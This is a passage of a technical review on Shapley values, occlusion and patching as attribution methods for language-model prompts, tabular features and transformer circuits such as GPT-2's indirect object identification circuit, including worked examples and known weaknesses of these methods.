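# Shapley values, occlusion and patching as attribution methods for language models and their circuits

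## Attribution scores, Shapley values and the parts of a transformer

An attribution method divides the credit for a machine learning model's output among parts of the system that produced it. For a language model, the output might be the next word, and the parts might be words of the prompt, documents from the training data or components inside the network. Each part gets a number called its attribution score. One large family of methods finds this score by removing or replacing a part, running the model again and measuring how much the output changes.

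Three research communities built such methods more or less separately. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) sort them by what receives the score. Feature attribution scores pieces of an input, data attribution training examples, and component attribution internal parts such as neurons and layers. They argue that the three areas use nearly the same techniques. Greying out a patch of an image, dropping one training example and retraining the model, and overwriting one activation (the numbers an internal component outputs during a run) are the same experiment on different parts. All three areas also have methods that replace the experiment with a gradient, the slope of the output with respect to a small change.

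Zhang and colleagues also record the objection that each field has its own measures of success, since a data attribution method competes with other ways to select training data, and a component attribution method competes with other ways to prune a network. That is a reason to keep separate benchmarks, but the same technique still works across fields. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied one family of algorithms to segments of a prompt, the training images of an image classifier and the internal components of a language model. The computation required differs, because each additional test of a prompt segment takes one more run of the model, while each additional test of a training example requires retraining.

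### Turning a model into a game

Cooperative game theory, the study of how to split a joint gain, provides common terms for describing these experiments. A cooperative game has a set N of n players and a value function v that assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S, or subset of the players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, describe a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up that day. Suppose the company knows its profit for every possible set of employees, from nobody to everybody. It must then decide how much of the full-staff profit each employee should get.

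As Chen and colleagues write, "Machine learning models are not coalitional games by default". A model takes complete inputs and runs with all its components, so there is no ready answer to what it would output for five words out of eight. To compute scores, one has to build the game by choosing the players, the value function and something to stand in for absent players.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which has eight tokens because "Krusty" and "Krab" are each split in two. An analyst can treat each token as a player, combine the two pieces of "Krusty" into one player, or, with a long prompt, use whole sentences as players.

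The value function v must give one number, computed from the model's output, for any coalition. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. After the Krusty Krab question, the most likely next token is "No", with a log-probability of about −1.02, which is a probability of about 36%. This log-probability can be v, though using the log-probability of "Yes" instead would define a different game with different attribution scores. Longer answers can require more scores. If each output token gets its own game, eight input tokens and a six-token answer give 48 scores.

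The analyst must also choose a baseline, which stands in for any player outside the coalition. They can delete an absent token, put a mask symbol in its place or sample a replacement. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) found in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that different ways of removing a feature give very different scores.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 existing explanation methods into this frame, describing each by how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the results. The first two choices determine v. The summary is needed because v has 2ⁿ entries, more than a million for twenty players, which is too many to read directly.

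### Occlusion and the Shapley value

The cheapest summary is occlusion, which statisticians call leave-one-out. It scores player i by the change in output when i alone is missing:

occlusion score of i = v(N) − v(N∖{i})

For n players this takes n + 1 runs. Covert and colleagues also list its mirror image, which adds one player to an empty coalition:

added-alone score of i = v({i}) − v(∅)

Both numbers are marginal contributions, the change in v when a player joins a coalition. In the first case the player joins everybody else, and in the second it joins nobody. The Shapley value takes in all the cases between. Its inventor, Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". To compute it, line the players up in some order and let them join one at a time, note how much v changes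 at the moment player i joins, and average that change over all n! orders. As a formula:

φᵢ(v) = Σ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i, and s is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, since those members can be arranged in s! ways and the players after i in (n − s − 1)! ways. With three players, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single player and 1/3 for the pair. Occlusion measures the case where S contains every other player, and its mirror image measures the case where S is empty. Together these two cases have two thirds of the weight with three players and a tenth with twenty.

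Why this average and not some other? The usual defence rests on four conditions, or axioms.

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the whole effect, Σ φᵢ(v) = v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: interchangeable players get equal scores. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
- Null player: a player that never changes anything gets nothing. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
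- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores, φᵢ(av + bw) = aφᵢ(v) + bφᵢ(w).

A scoring rule meets all four if and only if it is the Shapley value. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) credits this theorem to Shapley's 1953 work. The proof starts with a game in which a coalition earns 1 if it contains every member of some group T, and 0 otherwise. Players outside T are null players and get nothing. Members of T are interchangeable, so they split the 1 equally. Every game with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of games like this, so linearity determines the scores in every game.

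The Shapley value is the only score that satisfies all the axioms, but its rivals satisfy most of them. Occlusion, the added-alone score and the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition, all satisfy symmetry, null player and linearity. As Covert and colleagues point out, efficiency is what sets the Shapley value apart, so preferring it mostly means preferring scores that add up to the total.

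The drawback of that preference is that scoring "Krusty" as one word can give a different total from scoring its two fragments separately, even with the same model, prompt and baseline. Suppose a model gives the right answer only when three particular tokens are all present. Each token gets a Shapley value of 1/3. If two of them are treated as one player, that pair and the remaining token each get 1/2, so the pair's total drops from 2/3 to 1/2. The pair's total Banzhaf value stays the same (1/4 + 1/4 before merging, 1/2 after), but the Banzhaf values of the three separate tokens add up to 3/4 instead of 1.

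Researchers were already using Shapley values to explain models when Lundberg and Lee (2017) popularized them as SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They define an explanation as the sum of a constant, which represents the output with no feature known, and one term per feature. They showed that six existing methods share this form, including LIME, which fits a small linear model to the outputs for perturbed inputs. Only Shapley values have this form and also meet three conditions: the terms add up to the model's output, features absent from the input get zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature's marginal contributions rise or stay level.

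Lundberg and Lee also introduced Kernel SHAP, which estimates all the scores at once by fitting a weighted linear regression to a sample of coalitions. This takes fewer model runs than sampling each player's contributions separately. Five years later, Chen and colleagues counted 24 algorithms for Shapley explanations. All of them require someone to define the game first, and the uniqueness theorem doesn't determine which game to use.

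### The OR game and the AND game

Two simple two-player games show what the different summaries keep and lose. In the OR game, v is 1 if at least one player is present, and 0 otherwise. A prompt that states the same fact twice works roughly like this. In the AND game, v is 1 only when both players are present, as with a question that takes two facts to answer.

For OR, removing either player leaves v at 1, so both occlusion scores are 1 − 1 = 0. Adding either player to the empty coalition raises v from 0 to 1, so both added-alone scores are 1. The Shapley value averages a player's contribution over the two possible joining orders. The player who joins first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each player's Shapley value is 1/2.

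In the AND game, removing either player reduces the output from 1 to 0, so both occlusion scores are 1. Either player alone produces an output of 0, so both added-alone scores are 0. The first player to join contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so averaging over the two orders again gives each player a Shapley value of 1/2. The table adds a third game, in which each player contributes 1/2 regardless of the other.

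| Game | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | Occlusion | Added alone | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Sum | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |

In the OR game, occlusion gives each player a score of 0, although removing both players reduces the output to 0. In the AND game, it gives each player a score of 1, although there is only 1 unit of credit to share. The Shapley value avoids both mistakes, but it gives the same scores in all three games. Symmetry and efficiency require this, because two interchangeable players with a total of 1 must each receive 1/2. Equal Shapley values therefore don't show whether two players duplicate each other, are useless apart, or contribute independently.

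With two players, the Shapley value is the plain average of the occlusion score and the added-alone score. These scores differ exactly when the players interact, meaning that their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects. Averaging discards this difference, while reporting both scores would keep it.

That remedy weakens as the number of players grows. Suppose there are three players and any two are enough to produce the full value of 1. Removing one player from the full group changes nothing, and neither does adding one player to an empty group. Both scores are therefore zero for every player, while the Shapley value gives each player 1/3.

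### Components as players

The same games can also be defined on parts of the network. Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at each token position is a running total called the residual stream. Components read from it and add their outputs to it.

An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for the current token and each earlier one, then writes information from these tokens into the stream at the current position, drawing most on those with the highest weights. Each layer also has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time and whose internal units are called neurons. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into logits. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use as a test model,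 has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in all.

Attention heads make convenient players because many of them perform a recognisable function. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several, including successor heads, which handle ordered sequences. To remove a head from the coalition, the analyst replaces its output with zeros, with an average, or with its output on another prompt (activation patching), and then computes v from the logits.

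Coalitions of heads have a complication that coalitions of tokens lack. Later heads read what earlier heads wrote, so overwriting an earlier head can change the outputs of later heads that the analyst left alone. A head that is "present" computes as usual, but possibly on a changed input.

The frame also covers circuits, which *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes as small sets of interacting components, such as MLP neurons and attention heads, that together implement a specific function. A circuit is a coalition in the game. To claim that it carries out a behaviour is to claim that v stays close to v(N) when baseline values replace everything outside the circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is the degree to which this holds.

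### The indirect object identification task

Much of the work on component scores uses one circuit as its test case. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that break off just before a name. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. It can be solved by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

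Their main value function is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a difference that large makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name had a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, but its average probability was 49% because the model also gives probability to other words. The logit difference ignores those words. A head that only makes the model expect a name raises both logits equally, so it gets no credit under this measure, though it would under the log-probability of "Mary".

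*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task on GPT-2 small because the answer is one token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there is a literature to compare against. The accuracy there was 79.7%, far below 99.3%. The lower figure probably counts an answer as correct only when the right name is the model's top prediction, which is a stricter test than ranking it above one other name.

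Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups:

- Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name is a repeat.
- Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" to the token after it.
- Induction heads use that copied information to detect the same repeat by another route.
- S-inhibition heads (four of them; S stands for the subject, "John") carry the signal to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers' attention away from "John".
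- Name mover heads (three) attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Negative name mover heads (two) lower the logit of the name they attend to.
- Backup name mover heads (eight) take over the copying when the regular name movers are out of action.

Wang and colleagues kept these 26 heads and replaced the activations of the other heads with averages from sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's performance. They did not treat the MLPs as players and left them running throughout. Yet when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The 87% therefore measures the 26 heads together with every MLP in the network. A part that isn't included as a player cannot receive credit, however much the output depends on it.

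The OR game also arises in validating the circuit. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical paths in parallel and joins them with an OR. A circuit containing only one of the paths would be perfectly faithful, although the model uses both. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, expect real transformers to contain both AND structures, where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures, where parallel heads can do the same job.

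Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for AND and OR gates in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They sorted the connections between components by whether each shows up when removing parts from a normal run, when restoring parts in a corrupted run, or in both cases. The OR gates joined almost exclusively heads with the same function, while the AND gates typically joined heads with different functions. This match is informative because the sorting rule does not use the functions that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads, though it covers only one small model on one task. Two name movers that can replace each other could thus receive the same pair of Shapley values as a name mover and the S-inhibition head it depends on.

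## Faults of Shapley values found on tabular data

Researchers first found the main weaknesses of Shapley values on tabular data, where each row is one case, such as a loan applicant, and each column is a feature, such as income or age. The features are the players, and the model's prediction for a row is divided among them. Tabular data suits this work because researchers can generate it from a known formula and check the scores against that formula.

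### Why the axioms do not choose the game

Sundararajan and Najmi point out that Shapley value explanations involve two functions: the model f, which takes a row of feature values, and the value function v, which takes a coalition of features. The axioms constrain v but not how the analyst builds v from f. A feature that the model ignores can therefore get credit, despite the null player axiom, if the rule for filling in absent features lets that feature change v.

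The simplest rule fills in absent features from one fixed baseline row. Chen and colleagues show that the scores can then depend on an arbitrary choice of coding, using a linear model of height, weight and gender and a baseline of all zeros. A man's gender gets a score of 0 if the table codes men as 0, but −10 if it codes men as 1 and the developer adjusts the coefficients so that no prediction changes. An average row as the baseline gives the same score under both codings, but its gender value is halfway between male and female, which no real row contains.

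Sundararajan and Najmi do prove a uniqueness theorem about f itself for this rule. For a given row and baseline, it is the only method that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the null player axiom and two further conditions. The first is that changing a feature's units must not change its score. The second is that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its score. The analyst still has to choose the baseline, and Sundararajan and Najmi see some use in that freedom. For a rejected loan applicant, a baseline with the applicant's own age gives age a score of zero and leaves the credit to things the applicant can change.

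### Two ways to average over an absent feature

Instead of one baseline row, an analyst can average the prediction over many replacement values from the data. Write x_S for the values of the present features and X_rest for random values of the absent ones. The two common rules are:

marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S]

The marginal rule takes the absent features' values from any row at random, while the conditional rule takes them only from rows that match the present features.

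Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compare the rules on the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Both features are 0 or 1, they are equal in every row, and each value fills half the table. For the row (1, 1), the two games are:

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| v({x₁}) | 1 | 1 |
| v({x₂}) | 1/2 | 1 |
| v({x₁, x₂}) | 1 | 1 |
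| Shapley value of x₁ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 0 | 1/4 |

The two rules differ only in v({x₂}). Under the marginal rule, x₁ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 when x₂ is known, so the average prediction stays at 1/2. Under the conditional rule, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1. Either feature alone is then enough, as in the OR game, so the two split the credit equally even though the model never uses x₂.

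Janzing and colleagues think the marginal answer is right. They treat the model as a system whose inputs cause its output, and they ask what happens when someone sets an input by hand. Setting one of the model's inputs doesn't change the others, so the absent features should keep their ordinary joint distribution. That is why many people call marginal values "interventional". On this view, Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define SHAP by conditional expectations, but their software avoided the mistake by approximating those expectations with marginal ones.

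To support the argument, Janzing and colleagues tested both rules on linear models, defining a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the average. Marginal values came closer to this contribution. This can't settle the dispute, because that definition already assumes that only features in the formula deserve credit.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect on real data. They fitted a linear model to the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional values still gave credit to the other seven. They also found conditional values fragile when estimated directly from a table. If no other row shares any of the explained row's values, any single value identifies that row, and all features get equal scores.

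The argument for conditional values starts from a different problem: marginal scores can change even when predictions don't. The model g(x₁, x₂) = x₂ gives the same prediction as f, the model above, on every row that exists. Moving from f to g swaps the two marginal scores but leaves the conditional scores at 1/4 each. If x₁ is a person's sex and x₂ is a perfect proxy for it, a developer can reduce the marginal score for sex to zero by using g instead of f, without changing anyone's prediction.

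Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, came close to doing this with a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns over $50,000. They fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network agreed with the old one on 98.5% of the data, but its marginal score for sex was zero. The conditional scores of the two networks were similar. They therefore want to evaluate models only on the data manifold, the region of feature space where real cases lie.

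They also show that when a model is nearly perfect, conditional values measure how well each feature predicts the label. On a drug-use survey with ten yes-or-no features, they trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of features. Shapley values computed from those models' accuracies agreed with the conditional values of a single fixed model. Someone who shares Janzing's view could object that such scores describe the data as much as the model.

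*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice between marginal and conditional values a catch-22. Marginal values require predictions on unrealistic rows. Conditional values require a model of how all the features depend on one another, and they change when a column is duplicated. Suppose v is 1 when features A and B are both known and 0 otherwise, so that each gets 1/2. If we add a column C that copies B, the paper's formulas give 2/3 to A and 1/6 each to B and C. Two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore report different scores for a sensitive feature if only one of them counted its copy.

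One solution is to choose the kind of Shapley value according to the question. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends marginal values for explaining a model and conditional values for explaining the wider system that the data come from. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds a third kind, which, unlike the "interventional" values of Janzing and colleagues, uses known causal relations between the real-world features. An auditor would use marginal values to test whether a program reads the sex column, and conditional values to test whether its predictions carry information about sex.

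Marginal and conditional SHAP can both credit features that are unrelated to the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists them, along with LIME, among the methods that credit suppressor variables. These variables have no statistical association with the target, but a model can use them to subtract noise from another feature. The article counts this credit as a failure, but it is correct for someone who wants to know what the model uses.

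### Rows that cannot exist

Marginal replacement combines values from different rows, and some of the combinations are impossible. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model with gender and pregnancy status as features. Shuffling the pregnancy column creates pregnant men as often as pregnant women. They were criticizing permutation importance, which shuffles one column and measures how much the model's error grows, but marginal Shapley values mix rows in the same way.

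Hooker and Mentch measured the error on simulated data with ten features and known coefficients. The first five features each had a coefficient of 1. When the first two were correlated at 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked them above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The rankings were correct when the features were independent, and a linear model ranked them correctly in both cases, so the error required correlated features and a flexible model together.

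A smaller simulation shows the mechanism. The output depends on x₁ alone, but x₂ is strongly correlated with x₁, so the data lie along a diagonal. Near the diagonal, a random forest learns that only x₁ matters. Shuffling x₂ moves points into corners with no data, where each tree takes its prediction from one end of the diagonal or the other. This changes the predictions a lot, which makes x₂ look important.

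Frye and colleagues found similar errors in Shapley values themselves. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features that normally move together, and made 1% of the points outliers by flipping the first five features. An outlier detector classified every point correctly, so a good explanation should give those five features the five highest scores. Marginal values failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two thirds at the highest. Conditional values failed far less often. Computing marginal values mixes features from different rows, which created new outliers by breaking the correlations that the detector checked.

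The size of the error depends on how the model extrapolates. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the Boston Housing data, in which the average house value is about 22.5. A linear regression with interaction terms had the best test performance of the three they kept. For one house with a predicted value of 6.0 under this model, the property-tax feature had a SHAP value of 448, and the calculation included a prediction of −1000. Extrapolation had little effect on the random forest, because its predictions are averages of training values and so stay within their range.

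Borgonovo and colleagues propose restricting the shuffling. They transform each feature to a normal distribution, predict it from the other features, shuffle only the prediction errors and transform the result back. In the housing regression, this cut the permutation importance of one feature from about 220 to 0.72. The new rows provably follow the data distribution if the dependence between features is a Gaussian copula.

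The restricted method corrects the extrapolation, but it also makes a feature's importance depend on what information the other features already provide. Hooker and Mentch had taken equal coefficients to mean equal importance. Borgonovo and colleagues reuse the ten-feature simulation but put the true importance of each of the two correlated features at 0.033, down from 0.167 without correlation, because each now adds little information beyond the other.

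### A biased classifier that looks harmless

If an explanation depends on predictions for unrealistic rows, a dishonest developer can choose those predictions. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that exploit this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They started with a biased rule that uses only a sensitive feature. On COMPAS, a dataset about the risk that criminal defendants reoffend, the rule labelled every African American defendant high-risk and nobody else. They then altered copies of real rows as LIME or SHAP does, and trained a random forest to tell the copies from the originals. The finished classifier applies the biased rule to rows that the forest classifies as real, and a harmless rule based on a decoy feature to all others.

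The table gives the share of test rows in which the attack moved the sensitive feature out of first place. The last column shows how often the classifier built to fool SHAP agreed with the original biased classifier on real test rows.

| Dataset | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
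| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested | 80% |

The attack worked almost perfectly against LIME, and the classifiers used there agreed with the biased original on every test row. SHAP resisted the attack better when there were two decoys. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the efficiency axiom, which spreads the credit over several features when no single one explains the prediction. The results against SHAP are somewhat weakened because, on Communities and Crime, the classifier that always fooled SHAP followed the biased rule on only three quarters of real rows.

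The attack requires a detector that can recognise altered rows. LIME became very vulnerable once the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, passed 0.8. The attack began to work on SHAP at about 0.45, but it hid the bias completely only when the detector was very accurate. Exact conditional values would prevent the attack because they never use a prediction on an unrealistic row, but an auditor has to estimate them. Researchers were still proposing defences years later, such as *SHLIME* (2025).

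### Additive scores for models that do not add

Shapley values can mislead even when features are independent and the baseline is agreed. For a linear model with independent features, feature i gets βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is easy to interpret. Kumar and colleagues contrast this with a model that multiplies d independent features, each with an average of zero. If any feature is absent, the expected product is zero because that feature averages zero. So v(S) is zero for every coalition except the full one, as in the AND game, and every feature gets the same score, f(x)/d, even if their values differ.

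Suppose a model multiplies three features, each with an average of zero. If their values are 10, 1 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets a Shapley value of 1/3. This equal split is fair as a description of removal, because setting any one feature to its average makes the output zero. But it doesn't help someone who wants to change the prediction. Adding 1 to the smallest feature raises the output from 1 to 11, while adding 1 to the largest raises it only to 1.1.

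Kumar and colleagues partly blame additivity, which is part of the linearity axiom. They quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who called it "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms. Without additivity, one could give null players zero and split the total equally among the other players. That rule would be useless for a linear model, yet the Shapley value gives the same answer as that rule on the product model. One response is to use interaction indices, which score groups of features jointly.

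The sign of a score can mislead too. Kumar and colleagues consider f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0, and a person with x = 1 gets the maximum output of 2, so their Shapley value is 2. Any change in x would lower the output, but the positive score might lead this person to conclude that a higher x would raise it.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

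Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn that example into a general result. A user wants to know how a model responds when feature j moves by at most δ from its value in row x. The user has two possible behaviours in mind, such as rising and falling, and has to decide between them from the attribution scores alone. Specificity is the worst-case probability of accepting the first behaviour when it is the true one, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of rejecting it when the second is true. The theorem states that for every decision rule

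specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss that ignores the model already achieves equality.

The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Completeness is the efficiency axiom. Linearity here means that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients both meet these conditions. Integrated gradients adds up the model's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

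The first assumption is that the feature varies continuously around x, with part of the baseline distribution outside the range the user asks about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a piecewise linear function outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

The idea of the proof can be shown with one feature and a single baseline value b. Completeness forces the score to equal f(x) − f(b). Whatever shape f has near x, it can bend further away so that f(b) takes any value. A function that rises near x can therefore get the same score as one that falls there, and two functions that are identical near x can get different scores. With more features, linearity reduces any model that depends on only one of them to this case.

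A positive score therefore does not show that raising a feature raises the output, and a score of zero does not show that the feature is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical trial study that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

The theorem covers the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in simple models and trained networks. For the models axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the sign of the score at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope 25% to 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether scores revealed the direction and size of a feature's local effect. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular datasets, but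 every method was close to guessing on images.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that these theorems need highly non-linear models, and proves a different impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for scores given to groups of features. The paper somewhat overstates the contrast, since the counterexamples of Bilodeau and colleagues are piecewise linear curves with few bends.

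Some questions can still be answered. Most attribution methods recover the true effects in linear models. For a small enough change in one feature, the gradient reliably distinguishes a model that is sensitive to the change from one that isn't. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model many times on the changes of interest. Only one extra run is needed to find what happens when one feature takes its baseline value and the others stay the same. The difference in output is the occlusion score.

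## Scoring the tokens of a prompt

A prompt is a single string of text without the ready-made columns of a table, so anyone scoring its parts has to divide it first. They then choose a numerical measure of the model's answer, run the model on a sample of coalitions of these parts, compute scores from the results and estimate the error. The published methods differ mainly in how they carry out these steps.

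### Choosing the units

Scoring single tokens gives the most detail, but it takes the most computation and the scores are hard to interpret. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 200-token input that divides into eight meaningful parts. Scoring the parts instead of the tokens cuts the number of possible coalitions from 2²⁰⁰ to 256. Their method, FeatureSHAP, uses a language model to split programming requests written in English and a parser to split source code into statements.

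Automatic splitting makes the scores less repeatable, because moving a boundary can by itself change a requirement's score, as with the two halves of "Krusty". Vitale and colleagues ran the splitter ten times on each of 1,140 requests. On average, the most common split appeared in 86% of the runs, but for the least stable requests it appeared in only two of the ten.

### Choosing what to measure

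One way to score a shortened prompt is to use the log-probability of the original answer. The analyst places that answer after the shortened prompt and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. The model writes nothing new, so a single forward pass (one run of the network over a fixed text) covers the whole answer. The scores show which parts of the prompt made the model likely to write exactly this text. To explain one sentence of a long answer, the analyst adds up the log-probabilities of only that sentence's tokens and leaves the earlier sentences in place. Longer sentences have lower totals, so *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) uses the average per token instead.

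If the answer depends on one word, the analyst can measure that token alone, which answers the narrower question of why the model said "No" and not something else. The token's raw logit is a risky measure because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the logit can rise without the token becoming more likely. The log-probability and the logit difference don't have this problem.

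The remaining option is to let the model write a new answer to each shortened prompt and measure how similar it is to the original answer. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) compares word counts, weighted so that rare words matter more. Other papers compare embeddings, vectors that a separate model computes to represent a text's meaning. These scores measure how much the wording or content of the answer depends on each part of the prompt. They also work for commercial models that return only text. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* names GPT-5 and Claude as models that don't provide any log-probabilities.

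Similarity can miss real effects, though. Suppose removing a sentence cuts the probability of the answer "Paris" from 99% to 60%. The log-probability falls by 0.5, but a model that always picks its most likely word still answers "Paris", so the similarity stays at 1 and the sentence gets no credit. Similarity based on word counts can also mislead when the answer changes. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" share most of their words, whereas a faithful paraphrase may share few words with the original.

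### Three ways to compute the scores

Occlusion needs no sampling, because its n + 1 runs give exact scores.

Permutation sampling follows the definition of the Shapley value but averages each unit's credits over m random orders instead of all n! orders. It runs the model each time a unit joins.

The credits in each order add up to v(N) − v(∅), so their averages do too, even if only one order is sampled. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual scores are accurate. The standard error is a better check. It is the standard deviation of a unit's credits across orders divided by √m, where m is the number of orders sampled, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

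KernelSHAP gets the same values from a regression. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, give the weight of a coalition with s of the n players as

weight(S) ∝ (n − 1) / (C(n, s) × s × (n − s)), for 0 < s < n

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four units, a coalition of one or three gets weight 1/4 and a coalition of two gets 1/8. The analyst samples coalitions in proportion to these weights, runs the model on each, and finds the scores φᵢ that minimise the average of

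(v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ over the members of S)²

while forcing the scores to add up to v(N) − v(∅). If the fit covers every coalition with its proper weight, the solution is exactly the Shapley value. With a sample it is an estimate, and repeating the fit on fresh samples shows how much it varies.

An accurate estimate can take thousands of model runs per input. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues wanted scores for models that take images as well as text, where one image can fill more than a thousand tokens. They trained a small network to predict the KernelSHAP scores from the model's internal state. The network is 187 times faster than KernelSHAP, with little loss of accuracy, but training it requires computing many KernelSHAP estimates first.

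### A worked example with four units

Suppose a user asks where a meeting is, and the prompt contains four sentences:

- A: "The meeting is in Oslo."
- B: "Ana booked a room for it at the Oslo office."
- C: "An earlier email said Lisbon."
- D: "Lunch is at noon."

Let v be the log-probability of the answer sentence "It is in Oslo". The values of v in the table are invented, and the table leaves out sentence D because it never changes v.

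| None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −1 | −2 | −7 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 |

One random order is B, D, C, A. Adding B first raises v from −6 to −2, so B gets a credit of 4. D then gets 0, C gets −1, and A gets 1. In the reverse order, A gets 5, C gets −1, and D and B get 0. Averaging the credits from the two orders gives the exact Shapley values, because an order and its reverse always suffice when units interact only in pairs, and here only A and B interact.

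| | Occlusion | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 4 |

The four sentences together raise the log-probability by 4, but their occlusion scores add up to 0. Occlusion also gives B the same score as the sentence about lunch, because A already provides the information in B.

Even with exact scores, an additive model can't reproduce these values, because A and B together are worth less than the sum of their separate effects. The best additive fit to all the coalitions has an R² of 0.78. More runs reduce the standard error of the scores but can't improve this fit. An analyst should report both, and should measure the fit on coalitions not used to compute the scores.

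The next table counts model runs, storing and reusing each result. The 100 orders and 2,000 coalitions are illustrative settings.

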